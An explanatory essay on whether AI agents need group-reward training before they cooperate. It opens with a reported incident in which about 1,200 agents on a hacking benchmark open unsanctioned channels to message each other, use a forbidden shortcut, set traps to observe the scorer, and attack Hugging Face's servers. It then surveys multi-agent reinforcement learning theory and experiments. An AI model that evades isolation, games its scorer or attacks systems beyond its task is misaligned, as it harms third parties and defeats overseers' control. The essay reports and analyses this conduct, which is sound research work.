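# Do AI agents need group-reward training before they will cooperate?

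## The question and the terms needed to state it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task by repeatedly running a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had its own score and its own task, which was to break into a given piece of software through a given flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages. Their work from then on was largely joint, up to and including an attack on the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, counts more than 70,000 messages and files.

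Some of this is easy to understand, since an agent stuck on a hard task gains by asking other agents for help. But some agents also ran experiments to help the others that could ruin their own chances. Several volunteered to take down the program they had to break into, to see whether the system would then load an easier copy that the agents had prepared. If it did not, the volunteer would have nothing left to attack and would almost certainly fail.

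Training that rewards results shapes much of the behaviour of agents of this kind. If the developer had always rewarded each agent only for its own result, it would be hard to explain why an agent would be willing to give up its own score. That willingness would be much less surprising if the developer had, at some stage, rewarded agents for what a group achieved. Whether agents need such a stage before they will cooperate is a more general question than what happened at OpenAI, and the answer depends a good deal on what "cooperation" means.

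### Where the question came from

Around September 2026, a poster on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, made the suspicion specific by guessing that OpenAI had trained several copies of the model together and rewarded each copy with the sum of their results. Suppose that five agents each submit an answer and three are right. With separate rewards, three agents receive 1 and two receive nothing, but with the summed reward, all five receive 3. An agent can then earn more by failing its own task and enabling two others to solve theirs than by solving only its own. The poster compared this to animals that die to save relatives carrying the same genes. The comparison has some basis because agents launched in bulk usually have shared weights, meaning that they are copies of one model and one training update changes them all.

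A commenter wondered whether the hypothesis assumed too much, since sufficiently intelligent agents trained on tasks alongside one another might come to cooperate without any group reward. A respondent said this would require an agent to begin that training stage with ways of doing parts of its own task that involve other agents ("sub-policies"). The respondent was not sure whether an agent needs group reward to acquire these, but added that a perfect policy for a solo task would contain no cooperation, so an agent with no history of group reward would have to be imperfect to cooperate at all.

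Another post in the debate, *Self-sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, offers the explanation stated in its title. One commenter objected that the agents could not bind themselves to a bargain and had no reason to expect another round in which to collect on it; one message on the board had asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". *Liquid Intelligence* casts doubt on the group-reward explanation. It argues that if OpenAI had adopted such training, its newer models should be noticeably more cooperative, but in the post's small test GPT-5.6 Sol behaved only slightly differently from the older and smaller GPT-4.1-nano.

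The test was a public goods game, a standard example of a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each agent does better by not cooperating, though all would do better if all cooperated. For example, four players might each hold one coin. Every coin paid into the common pot becomes two, and the game divides the pot equally among the players. A player who pays in gets only half a coin back from that payment, but if all four pay, each ends up with two coins. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is relevant but weak evidence, because by METR's estimate that model supplied only about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI has since withdrawn even from its own researchers.

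OpenAI discloses part of the training history in its technical report on the incident. It trains its frontier models to communicate through an official collaboration tool and to launch helper agents. In rare cases during training, agents also improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI believes that the habit generalized from training with the tool, "where collaborating with other agents is beneficial". The passage does not specify how benefit was measured. "Beneficial" could describe an agent that passes its own test with an answer from a peer, or a team that shares one reward. METR's investigators had agreed with OpenAI to leave the origins of the behaviour in training outside their scope.

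### Policy, reward and sub-policy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In the standard formulation, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set out, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward (often zero) and finds itself in a new state. Its policy is the rule, learned in training, by which it chooses its next action from what it has seen. Strictly, the policy gives a probability for each possible action. Training looks for a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

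r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.82 if it arrives after 20 steps and about 0.37 after 100. Any step that doesn't bring the reward closer therefore reduces what the reward is worth, including a step spent on another agent's problem.

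An agent might have to repair a program with a failing test. It sees the files and the error message, and it can search, edit and run the tests. It receives a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes a final check and 0 if not. Over many attempts, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to success more probable. The policy develops habits, such as reproducing the error before changing anything or looking up an unfamiliar function in the documentation. Such a habit is a sub-policy, a part of the policy that the agent can use within a larger task.

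Now suppose a second agent starts work on a different fault in the same code, and both agents can write in a shared file of notes. The first agent might save itself thirty steps by reading a note. It might also ask a question, write down what it has found, agree on who looks at which module, or pause its own repair to fix something that is blocking the other agent. These are cooperative sub-policies because they involve other agents. They differ in how closely they resemble what the agent did when it worked alone. Reading another agent's note is so similar to reading documentation that an agent trained alone might do it at the first opportunity, but nothing in its solo training resembles pausing its own repair to help another agent.

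This is why the reply on LessWrong emphasized the starting policy, which is what the model already does when a stage of training begins, whether learned from earlier training or from human text. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent at least occasionally tries. If the agent never asks a neighbour anything, training cannot reward it for asking. If it asks once in a hundred attempts and this helps, training can reinforce the behaviour. Where a cooperative sub-policy first comes from is therefore a separate question from what keeps it in the policy, and group reward might be necessary for either or neither.

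### The possible training histories

Training setups differ in who is present in an episode (one attempt from start to finish) and, independently, in whose result determines the reward. The labels "trained alone" and "trained in a group" are too coarse to capture both differences. In single-agent training, the agent works alone and is rewarded only for its own result. In multi-agent training, several agents are in the same episode, and the reward can be individual or group. Individual reward depends only on the agent's own result, even if others are present. Group reward depends on the group's result, and every member receives it. The literature also calls it team, shared or collective reward.

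| Training history | Who acts | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human text only | Nobody; the model learns to predict the next piece of text that people wrote | No task reward; training corrects wrong predictions |
| Single-agent training | One agent, alone | The agent's own result |
| Multi-agent training with individual reward | Several agents in the same episode | For each agent, its own result |
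| Subagents rewarded for the orchestrator's result | An orchestrator, which hands out parts of a task, and subagents, which carry them out | The orchestrator's final result, which also counts as the subagents' reward |
| Multi-agent training with group reward | Several agents, each of which may have its own task | The group's combined result, which every member receives |

A real model has usually gone through several of these kinds of training in sequence. A language model is first trained on human text, which is full of people asking for advice, answering strangers and making sacrifices for a team. Even if all its later training is single-agent, it has already learned from examples of cooperation, unlike an untrained agent in a simple game.

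By the definition above, training subagents on the orchestrator's result is a form of group reward, because everyone's reward depends on one joint outcome. But a subagent normally submits no answer of its own, so it has no score to lose. The LessWrong post concluded that such training might make subagents treat themselves as disposable without teaching an agent to forgo a score it could have had. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent rewarded for doing what the orchestrator asks may learn to follow any instructions it meets in its surroundings, and might then give up its score simply because another agent told it to. If group reward causes the sacrifice, an agent's willingness should rise and fall with its own estimate of what the group gains, whereas if obedience causes it, willingness should depend on who is giving orders and how insistently.

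When agents have separate tasks, the group reward is usually the sum or average of their results. Du and colleagues describe both a single common reward and distinct rewards whose average the agents jointly try to raise. If the number of agents is fixed, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, so the same policy is best under either.

Group reward makes it hard to work out which agent's action caused the reward, a problem called credit assignment. If one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, both receive the same reward. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, as Du and colleagues note, but they leave the agents exposed to social dilemmas. Either arrangement can therefore fail to produce cooperation.

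### Three senses of "cooperate"

"Cooperation" ordinarily covers both reading a colleague's notes and failing one's own task to help the colleague. If an agent is rewarded only for its own task, reading the notes can raise its reward, while failing the task lowers it.

*Using others' help* raises the agent's own expected reward. According to METR, the message board in the OpenAI incident began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Individual reward gives an agent good reason to do this if useful help is available. The agent may still use help poorly, and a joint success does not prove otherwise, because ten agents will often beat one merely by making ten attempts. A fair comparison is best-of-N, in which N agents work separately and the best result counts. Only what a group achieves beyond that is a gain from working together.

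*Helping at no loss to oneself* leaves the helper's expected reward unchanged. For example, the agent that started the board passed on its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more computing budget left. Training on individual reward neither strengthens nor weakens this habit, so what the agent does depends on its starting policy or on habits it picked up elsewhere. Help rarely leaves the reward completely unchanged, though, because writing a message takes a few steps, and a discount factor below 1, or any other pressure to finish quickly, penalizes extra steps.

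*Costly help* is an action that raises another agent's expected reward and lowers the helper's own. When reward is shared, the helper's loss has to be measured on its own result, as it would be under individual reward. In the example of the five agents, the agent whose failure enables two others to succeed loses one point on its own task and gains two through the others, so the reward it actually receives goes up. If we measured the loss by that reward, help would never count as costly when group reward gives the helper a net gain.

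An agent can also misjudge how much reward it would give up by helping. Many of the volunteers in July believed that their score was already lost. They had seen the secret string for their task, which other agents had worked out by a forbidden shortcut, and they expected the scorer to find this in their records and disqualify them. They therefore thought they had nothing to lose from an experiment that would ruin their score. METR understands that this belief was false. By its account, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the string. An agent's choice is explained by the loss it expects, since its policy works from what the agent has seen, but what training then strengthens depends on the reward it actually receives. The clearest examples of helping at a sacrifice are therefore agents that thought they still had something to lose, and METR's evidence on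 them is mixed. One with a very large budget left worried that ending its run early would forfeit its chance of success. It agreed after others pressed it, though it too suspected that its chance was already close to nil. Another, which had proposed a way of leaving traps to observe the scorer, removed its own trap minutes before submitting because the risk to its task seemed too high.

### Two senses of "needed"

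The claim that agents need group reward can mean that nothing else will make them cooperate. One population of agents that cooperates without group reward at any point in its training history would refute this. Such a case is hard to confirm, because developers rarely publish a complete enough account of their training to rule out group reward.

The claim can also mean that group reward is the usual or easiest way to get cooperation. A counterexample does not refute that version. Individual reward may also produce cooperation if partners are chosen very carefully or training runs ten times as long, but a developer with little time would still use group reward. Testing the claim requires comparing how much effort and training different methods need to reach the same level of cooperation. It is not obvious that group reward would need less, since a shared reward gives each agent little information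 about its own contribution.

These distinctions matter because evidence about one sense of cooperation often doesn't apply to another. If agents trained alone make good use of a colleague's notes, that refutes the strict claim for using help, but it doesn't show whether they would answer a question when they gain nothing by it, let alone give up their own task. Similarly, even if costly help never appeared without group reward, a company whose agents only have to share findings and divide up files might not need to train them on group reward, since that work may never require a sacrifice. Agents that have learned under group reward to sacrifice their own score may still work together poorly, because a member that contributed nothing to a success received the same reward as the one that brought it about.

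## What the rewards predict in theory

### Whether a perfect solo policy would cooperate

The LessWrong respondent who thought a perfect solo policy would contain no cooperation was relying on discounting, which makes a delayed reward worth less. Suppose an agent needs 40 steps to finish its task and earn a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.99. At the start, that reward is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. If the agent spends ten extra steps answering another agent's question, the reward is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Individual reward doesn't compensate for this loss, so a policy that answers questions is never the best one, and long enough training should remove the habit.

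This is correct for giving help, as long as the helper gets nothing in return and delay reduces its reward. Developers have good reason to penalise delay, since every step uses computing power.

The argument fails for taking help. Suppose that reading another agent's notes takes two steps, and that useful notes save thirty. If p is the chance that the notes are useful, reading them pays when

0.99² × (p / 0.99³⁰ + 1 − p) > 1

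This holds once p exceeds about 0.06, so an agent with a purely individual reward should read the notes even if they are useless nine times in ten. An agent trained alone cannot have learned this, because it never had notes to read. The best policy for a task can differ depending on whether other agents are present, even when the individual reward is the same. The LessWrong argument treats the two policies as the same.

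Real agents see only part of their environment, so a perfect policy for them is the best one possible with incomplete observations. Du and colleagues describe the standard model of this case. The best policy spends steps gathering information whenever the information is worth more than the delay, and other agents are one possible source. A policy that already knew the shortest route to the answer would ignore other agents' notes, but it would also ignore the documentation and never run a test to diagnose a problem.

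However, if writing notes takes time and brings the writer nothing, individually rewarded agents have an incentive to read notes but not to write them. In one swarm of identical language-model agents, discussed later, individually rewarded copies stopped communicating. Agents may still write some notes that others can use, because an agent on a long task has its own reasons to record what it has tried. Asking a question can also benefit the agent that asks it, but it is harder to explain why another agent would answer.

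The predictions change when agents face tasks that they probably cannot solve alone. An agent with a 2% chance of success has an expected reward of about 0.02. Spending ten steps on another agent's problem reduces that by about a tenth, or 0.002, whereas the same delay reduced the reward of the agent that was sure to succeed by 0.06. Asking for help is worthwhile even if it takes twenty steps, provided it raises the chance of success from 2% to 2.5%. Individual reward still penalizes such an agent for helping, but so weakly that a habit of helping learned from human text could easily survive. The solo-optimality argument therefore applies best to capable agents on tasks within their reach, and the agents in July often faced tasks they were unlikely to solve alone.

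### How much shared reward makes helping pay

Suppose that helping lowers the helper's expected reward by 0.05 and raises one teammate's by 0.40. The group gains 0.35, but under individual reward the helper is simply worse off. Now let training reward each agent with a mixture:

reward = (1 − t) × own result + t × mean result of the group

With t at 0 this is individual reward, and with t at 1 it is group reward. OpenAI used the same mixture to train its agents for the video game Dota 2, as *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains. When one agent in a group of n helps, its own result falls by 0.05 and the group mean rises by 0.35/n. Helping therefore raises the helper's reward if

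t × 0.35/n > (1 − t) × 0.05

or, solved for t,

t > 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35/n)

With two agents, t has to exceed about 0.22. With ten, it has to exceed about 0.59, because the same helpful act moves the mean by only a fifth as much. In a group of 1,200, roughly the number of agents that found the message board in July, t would have to exceed 0.99.

If the mixture uses the group sum instead of the mean, helping raises the helper's reward when t × 0.35 exceeds (1 − t) × 0.05, which happens once t exceeds 0.125 in a group of any size. With a fixed number of agents, the sum and the mean favour the same policy under pure group reward. The choice between them matters in a mixture because the sum gives the group's part n times as much weight relative to the agent's own result.

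In both calculations, helping raises an agent's reward if the weight on a teammate's result, divided by the weight on the agent's own, exceeds one eighth. That threshold is the helper's loss divided by the teammate's gain (0.05/0.40). With the sum, the ratio of weights is t. With the mean, it is t/n divided by (1 − t + t/n), which shrinks as the group grows unless t rises to compensate.

The fraction needed also depends on how many agents benefit. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) calculated the smallest fraction of the group's total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best joint outcome stable. For a dilemma in which cooperating costs the player c and gives b to every other player, this fraction is c / (b(n − 1) − c). With the numbers above and two players, it is 1/7, which is equivalent to t = 1/8 because Apt and Schäfer leave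 the player's own payoff at full weight. As n grows, the fraction falls towards zero because each act of cooperation helps more players.

| Agents in the group | Help reaches one teammate: mean | Help reaches one teammate: sum | Help reaches every teammate: mean | Help reaches every teammate: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

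The table gives the value that t must exceed, assuming that each agent who receives help gains 0.40. Fixing one colleague's module belongs in the left-hand columns, and posting a discovery that everyone can use belongs on the right. The July volunteers' offer was closer to the second case, since one experiment could tell many agents whether a method worked. A fairly small group component in their training could therefore have been enough to make such sacrifices worthwhile, if the benefit was as large and widespread as the volunteers hoped.

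Developers could also avoid the dilution by sharing reward more selectively. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep and still do better by cooperating. In one of their games, the players stand in a circle and each can help only the next. If every player splits the part it gives up equally among all the others, then with the numbers above it can keep 89% in a group of two but only 47% in a group of ten. If it gives that part only to the player whose help it depends on, it can keep 89% however large the circle is. So developers would need much less sharing if they rewarded small working teams within a large population rather than the population as a whole.

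### From a reward that pays to a policy that is learned

These thresholds mark where helping earns an agent more, but training may still not find the helpful policy. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the threshold with agents that had to learn. They first trained agents on their own rewards and then gradually increased the share given to others, because they reasoned that agents with selfish habits would be the hardest to convert. In a game where seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if a patch is stripped bare, the group collected about 295 apples per episode when each agent kept 33% of its reward, and about 540 when each kept 29%. In a second game, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the agents did best when each kept 25%. At that level, a teammate's apple counted half as much as an agent's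 own, compared with one eighth in the worked example.

The river game also produced a clear case of an agent giving up its own apples to help the group. In a recording made after training with shared rewards, one agent spent all its time cleaning the river and picked no apples. Its only reward was its share of what the others picked.

The exact thresholds are uncertain because each game had only five training runs, and they also depend on the agents' starting policies. When Willis and colleagues started from policies trained alone, slightly less sharing was enough, although learning took longer. Without any sharing, these agents did not learn to cooperate in either game. This directly supports the claim that agents need group reward, but only in two games and for simple agents that had no human text to learn from.

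Even full group reward may not be enough if the benefit of helping is hard to see. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) gave two agents a locked door each and a single key to share. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both agents earn a larger one if both doors are opened. To earn the larger reward, the first agent has to put the key down after using it. It gives up almost nothing by doing so, but the second agent cannot tell that the key was left for it. All nine learning algorithms they tested ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random, and several learned never to drop the key.

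Part of the trouble is that dropping the key helps only if the other agent has already learned to find and use it. Similarly, if the teammate in the worked example uses the help only with probability q, the expected benefit is 0.40 × q, and below q = 1/8 helping lowers the agent's expected reward even under full group reward. Early in training, when partners often fail to use help, agents may therefore learn not to give it. Malenfant and Richards found that a simple algorithm could solve the key task once it received a record of the agent's own last action, though its success varied a lot between runs.

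Larger groups make learning harder. Suppose each agent's result varies independently of the others'. Under the group sum, a helpful act always adds 0.35, but each additional agent adds random variation to the total. The number of episodes needed to detect the effect grows in proportion to group size, so ten agents need about five times as many as two. Switching to the mean doesn't help, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.

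### Why shared weights do not produce costly help by themselves

Under individual reward, shared weights do not necessarily lead training to favour help between copies, because of the way training assigns credit. This is true even though an update that makes one copy more helpful makes all of them more helpful, and they all benefit.

Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of reinforcement learning algorithms, take each action and ask how good the result was. They then adjust the weights to make the action more probable, by an amount that depends on that result. Suppose that N copies act in the same episode. Copy i sees oᵢ, takes action aᵢ and obtains the result Rᵢ. Adapting the formula that Du and colleagues give, the average update under individual reward is

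Σᵢ E[ Rᵢ × ∇log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) ]

Here π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and ∇log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more probable. E stands for the average over many episodes, and the sum runs over all the copies. Under group reward, using the sum of the results, the update becomes

Σᵢ E[ (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) × ∇log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) ]

The additional terms, which individual reward leaves out, multiply one copy's action by another copy's result. Only these terms give a copy credit for how its action affected other copies.

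Suppose copy 1 helps copy 2. Helping lowers copy 1's reward by 0.05, so copy 1's part of the update makes helping less probable. The help raises copy 2's reward by 0.40, but copy 2's part of the update credits this gain to copy 2's own actions, such as reading the message and following the advice. The copies share weights, so both changes affect every copy. The next version of the model is slightly more likely to accept help and slightly less likely to offer it.

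Copy 2 also decides at some point whether to help somebody, but its gain of 0.40 does not reinforce helping on average if it makes that decision independently of whether it received help. The gain is then just as likely to coincide with declining as with helping, so the two effects cancel out over many episodes.

The exception is when the copies' actions are correlated. Let ρ be the difference between an agent's chance of receiving help when it helps and its chance when it doesn't. An agent that helps then earns 0.40 × ρ − 0.05 more on average than one that doesn't, which is positive when ρ exceeds one eighth. If all copies always make the same choice, ρ is 1, so each gains 0.35 when they all help, and they can learn to help from individual reward alone.

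Such a correlation is less common than it sounds. Training compares the results of helping and declining after an agent has seen a given message, so the copies' choices must still be correlated when the message is held fixed. In most training they are not, because each copy makes its own random draw when it chooses, even if the message makes both copies likely to help. For their choices to be correlated, the copies would need to share the random draw, or training would have to try out random changes to the weights and apply each change to all the copies at once.

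While it is working, an agent might also conclude that its copies will help if it helps, if it knows that they face the same choice and think as it does. An agent can reason this way even if training never rewarded helping. The reasoning works best when the agents are in symmetrical positions, but it is less convincing for a single volunteer whose sacrifice ends its own chances while the others carry on.

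### Repeated dealings

An agent may also help because it expects something in return. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the game is played only once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

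Now suppose that the same two players meet again and again, and that a reward in the next round is worth δ times as much as one now. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A player that keeps cooperating receives

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. Cooperation can therefore be stable without any group reward if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before it. Tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy that copies the other player's last move, needs δ to be at least two thirds, because a defector can restore cooperation after one bad round.

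For agents in training, δ depends on how soon the next round comes and how likely it is to come at all. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and another round certain, δ stays above 0.5 if rounds are no more than about 68 steps apart. The help in the worked example is easier to sustain because the helper gives up little relative to what the other agent gains. If two agents take turns needing help, equally often, trading this help is stable once δ reaches 0.05/0.40, again one eighth, so rounds can be about 200 steps apart.

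Repeated play does not always lead to cooperation. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, since nothing follows. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Willis and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that even without a known end, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not rule out bad outcomes. Two players that always defect also have no reason to change, so the result of training depends on where it starts. They add that shirking is often hard to detect. An agent must also be able to recognize whom it is dealing with, which is difficult among many identical copies with changing names.

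Helping others can also benefit the helper without any bargain. In a third game in the 2025 paper, five agents eat mushrooms. A red one gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 divided among all five, so the eater immediately gets 0.6 less by choosing green. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so the other agents then eat more green ones, and the first agent gets a share of each. Willis and colleagues found that eating green was the better policy even for a selfish agent. Agents trained in the full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of green ones came many steps later. Agents learned to eat more green ones only when training started with a single agent and added the others one at a time.

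Individual reward can support a good deal of helping, provided that the helper is still around to benefit. Two agents that keep exchanging findings during a long task meet this condition, but an agent that gives up its only chance of success and has no later round does not.

### Kinship and selection between groups

In biology, an animal that dies for its relatives collects nothing either, and such behaviour can still evolve. The explanation is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who published it in 1964. A gene for helping spreads if

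r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r measures how much more likely the relative is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. The LessWrong post that proposed the group-reward hypothesis used this reasoning. An animal that dies to save four siblings, each with a 50% chance of carrying its gene for self-sacrifice, loses one copy of the gene and saves two on average. With r = 0.5, b = 4 and c = 1, the rule holds.

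Helping raises the helper's reward when t × 0.40 > 0.05, which is Hamilton's rule with t in place of r. In training, r corresponds to how much a teammate's result counts in the helper's own reward. This is t in the mixture with the group sum and 0 under individual reward, however similar the agents are. Identical weights do not make r equal to 1 for copies of a model. If they did, the rule would favor helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. A gene spreads because the relatives that carry it survive and reproduce, but weights change according to the credit that training assigns, and under individual reward the recipient's gain gives no credit to the helper's action. The analogy supports the post's suggestion that group reward can produce sacrifice, but it gives no reason to expect sacrifice from shared weights alone.

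Another commenter on LessWrong proposed a route to cooperation that seemed to need no group reward. If a swarm of agents that help one another when the sacrifice is small competed with a swarm whose members look after only themselves, the helpful swarm would probably win. Its policy would survive, even though nobody had ever rewarded an agent for making a sacrifice.

The arithmetic supports this. Take two groups of ten agents, one with nine helpers and the other with one. Each helper lowers its own result by 0.05 and raises the result of a randomly chosen member of its group by 0.40. The average change in an agent's result is as follows:

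| | Helpers | Non-helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Group with nine helpers | +0.31 | +0.40 |
| Group with one helper | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Average over both groups | +0.27 | +0.08 |

Non-helpers do better than helpers within each group, but helpers do better on average across both groups because most of them are in the group where help is plentiful. A process that compares agents only within their own group will remove helping, while one that compares whole groups will favour it. The helpers' advantage depends on their being grouped together. If every group had the same mixture, helpers would receive no more help than anyone else, and they would do worse because they give up some reward to help.

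Du and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which the agents' motivations evolved over many generations. Cooperation emerged in the version with selection between groups. Du and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because selection on individual success has long been known not to produce altruism by itself.

Competition between swarms is not much of an alternative to group reward. If the swarm with the best total result survives, the group's result determines which policy continues, and that is a kind of group reward, applied to whole policies rather than single actions. Someone in the thread also replied that AI companies don't seem to train this way. They usually reward a model for whether its answer passes a check, without making it compete against other versions of itself, and no laboratory is publicly known to train language models through contests between swarms.

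A weaker form of such selection could still happen without anyone planning it. A company might try several ways of training, each with individual reward only, and release the model whose agents did best when they worked together. This would favour helpful agents, but choosing among a handful of models provides far less information than the millions of individual rewards that shaped each one. The choice could therefore preserve an existing tendency to help, but it is much less likely to create a willingness to sacrifice that every individual reward discouraged.

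## Game experiments comparing individual and group reward

In a simple game, a researcher can change who receives the reward and keep everything else the same. The agents usually start out acting at random and have never learned from human text, so any cooperation they show comes from their training in the game.

### Social dilemmas that unfold over time

In the coin game and the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates or defects in a single move. An agent that has to walk around, find things and time its actions never faces such a simple choice. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore defined the dilemma for whole policies. They take some policies that count as cooperative and some that count as defecting, play them against each other in every combination, and average the total rewards. This gives four numbers.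 Two cooperators get R each and two defectors get P each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The first three conditions mean that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, better than being exploited, and better than taking turns exploiting each other. Under the last condition, the agents still have a reason to defect. The reason is greed if T > R, because exploiting a cooperator brings the highest reward, and fear of being exploited if P > S.

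Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents, each on its own reward. They used the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN), in which a neural network learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. In their game Gathering, both agents collect apples worth 1 each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while, leaving the shooter alone with the apples. Firing itself earns no reward. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and less where they were plentiful.

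In Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close by. The wolves learned to hunt together more often as this bonus grew. Some pairs met up before chasing the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Neither wolf needed a reward for what happened to the other, because its own reward was larger when the other was nearby.

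A larger neural network made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn, since hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more than hunting alone. This bears on the LessWrong commenter's suggestion that sufficiently intelligent agents might come to cooperate without group reward. In these games, greater capacity helped agents learn whichever difficult behaviour earned reward, and in Gathering that was attacking the other agent.

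In both games, the agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more, even though caring about later rounds makes cooperation easier to sustain in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, the likely reason is that removing a rival benefits the shooter only afterwards, when it has the apples to itself.

### A shared resource

Individual reward caused more damage in a game where agents could use up the resource they all depended on. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) let agents harvest apples that grow back faster when more apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples remain within two squares. The chance is 1% if one or two remain, and zero until the episode ends if none do. Agents can again fire a beam that removes another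 agent from the game for 25 steps.

A single agent learned to harvest sustainably, since it alone would benefit from any apple it left. Groups of agents, each learning separately with DQN, went through three phases. For about 900 episodes they wandered fairly aimlessly and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became efficient pickers and stripped the map, until they were collecting less than half as many apples per episode as when they had acted at random. The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its starting level.

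The harvest recovered because the agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam, at first when apples were scarce and later even when there were many. With some agents always out of the game, the rest could not strip the map so quickly. The total harvest alone therefore does not show whether agents are cooperating. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. When they gave it to only one of the twelve agents, it took over a territory, kept the others out and looked after the apples inside. The other eleven generally used up the apples everywhere else.

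In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) repeated Perolat and colleagues' experiment. With DQN they saw the same collapse and recovery, though in only one run. They also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. Agents trained with PPO on their own apples never stopped overharvesting under any setting they tried, even with prolonged training. A possible reason is that PPO learns only from recent episodes, which contain nothing but overharvesting once every agent does it. DQN also learns from a store of older experience. Even the unfriendly kind of recovery that Perolat and colleagues observed may therefore depend on the algorithm.

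Caftory and colleagues next replaced the apple reward with one learned from group results. They compared pairs of episodes by the group's total harvest and trained a neural network to score each action, so that the episode with the larger harvest had the higher total score. Each agent then trained with PPO on the scores of its own actions. With this reward, the agents stopped overharvesting and settled into stable cooperation.

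In one version, the network learned to give a lower score for eating an apple with no others around it. This is a group reward with credit already assigned to individual acts. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a low score for doing so, whereas an ordinary group reward would give every agent a lower reward for a poor harvest.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group reward. Caftory and colleagues suggest that the scoring network, which learned from up to 5,000 stored episodes, may have kept information from before the collapse that the ordinary PPO agents had lost. They also don't report results for agents trained directly on the group's total harvest. Experiments by Willis and colleagues partly fill this gap, because their agents harvested far more in a similar game once they gave away enough of their reward.

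A reward for the total harvest also doesn't depend on who gets the apples, so group reward can lead some agents to go without while others eat well, even if the trainer never asked for that sacrifice. In one version, the harvest improved while the division among agents became steadily less equal. Equality stayed high when Caftory and colleagues also used it to compare episodes.

### Hunting for oneself and for the group

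Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Sharing is Not Needed*, found a game in which agents did better the less they shared. A group of simulated predators chases a single prey, which is also learning. One bite in five kills it. The kill brings a fixed total reward, and each predator's share is proportional to

(d + 1 − k)⁻ˢ

Here d is the predator's distance from the kill, k is the smallest possible distance between two agents, and s is what Zhao and colleagues call the selfish index. When s is 0, all predators receive equal shares regardless of distance. When s is 2, a predator at distance k + 1 receives a quarter as much as one at distance k. When s is 10,000, the highest of the seven values tested, nearly everything goes to the nearest predator.

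Each predator has its own policy and acts only on what it observes. During training, the algorithm evaluates each action using the observations and predicted actions of the whole group. After 60,000 episodes, the most selfish predators made the most kills. Selfish groups made steadily more kills as predators were added, but groups that shared rewards equally did no better with more members and sometimes did worse.

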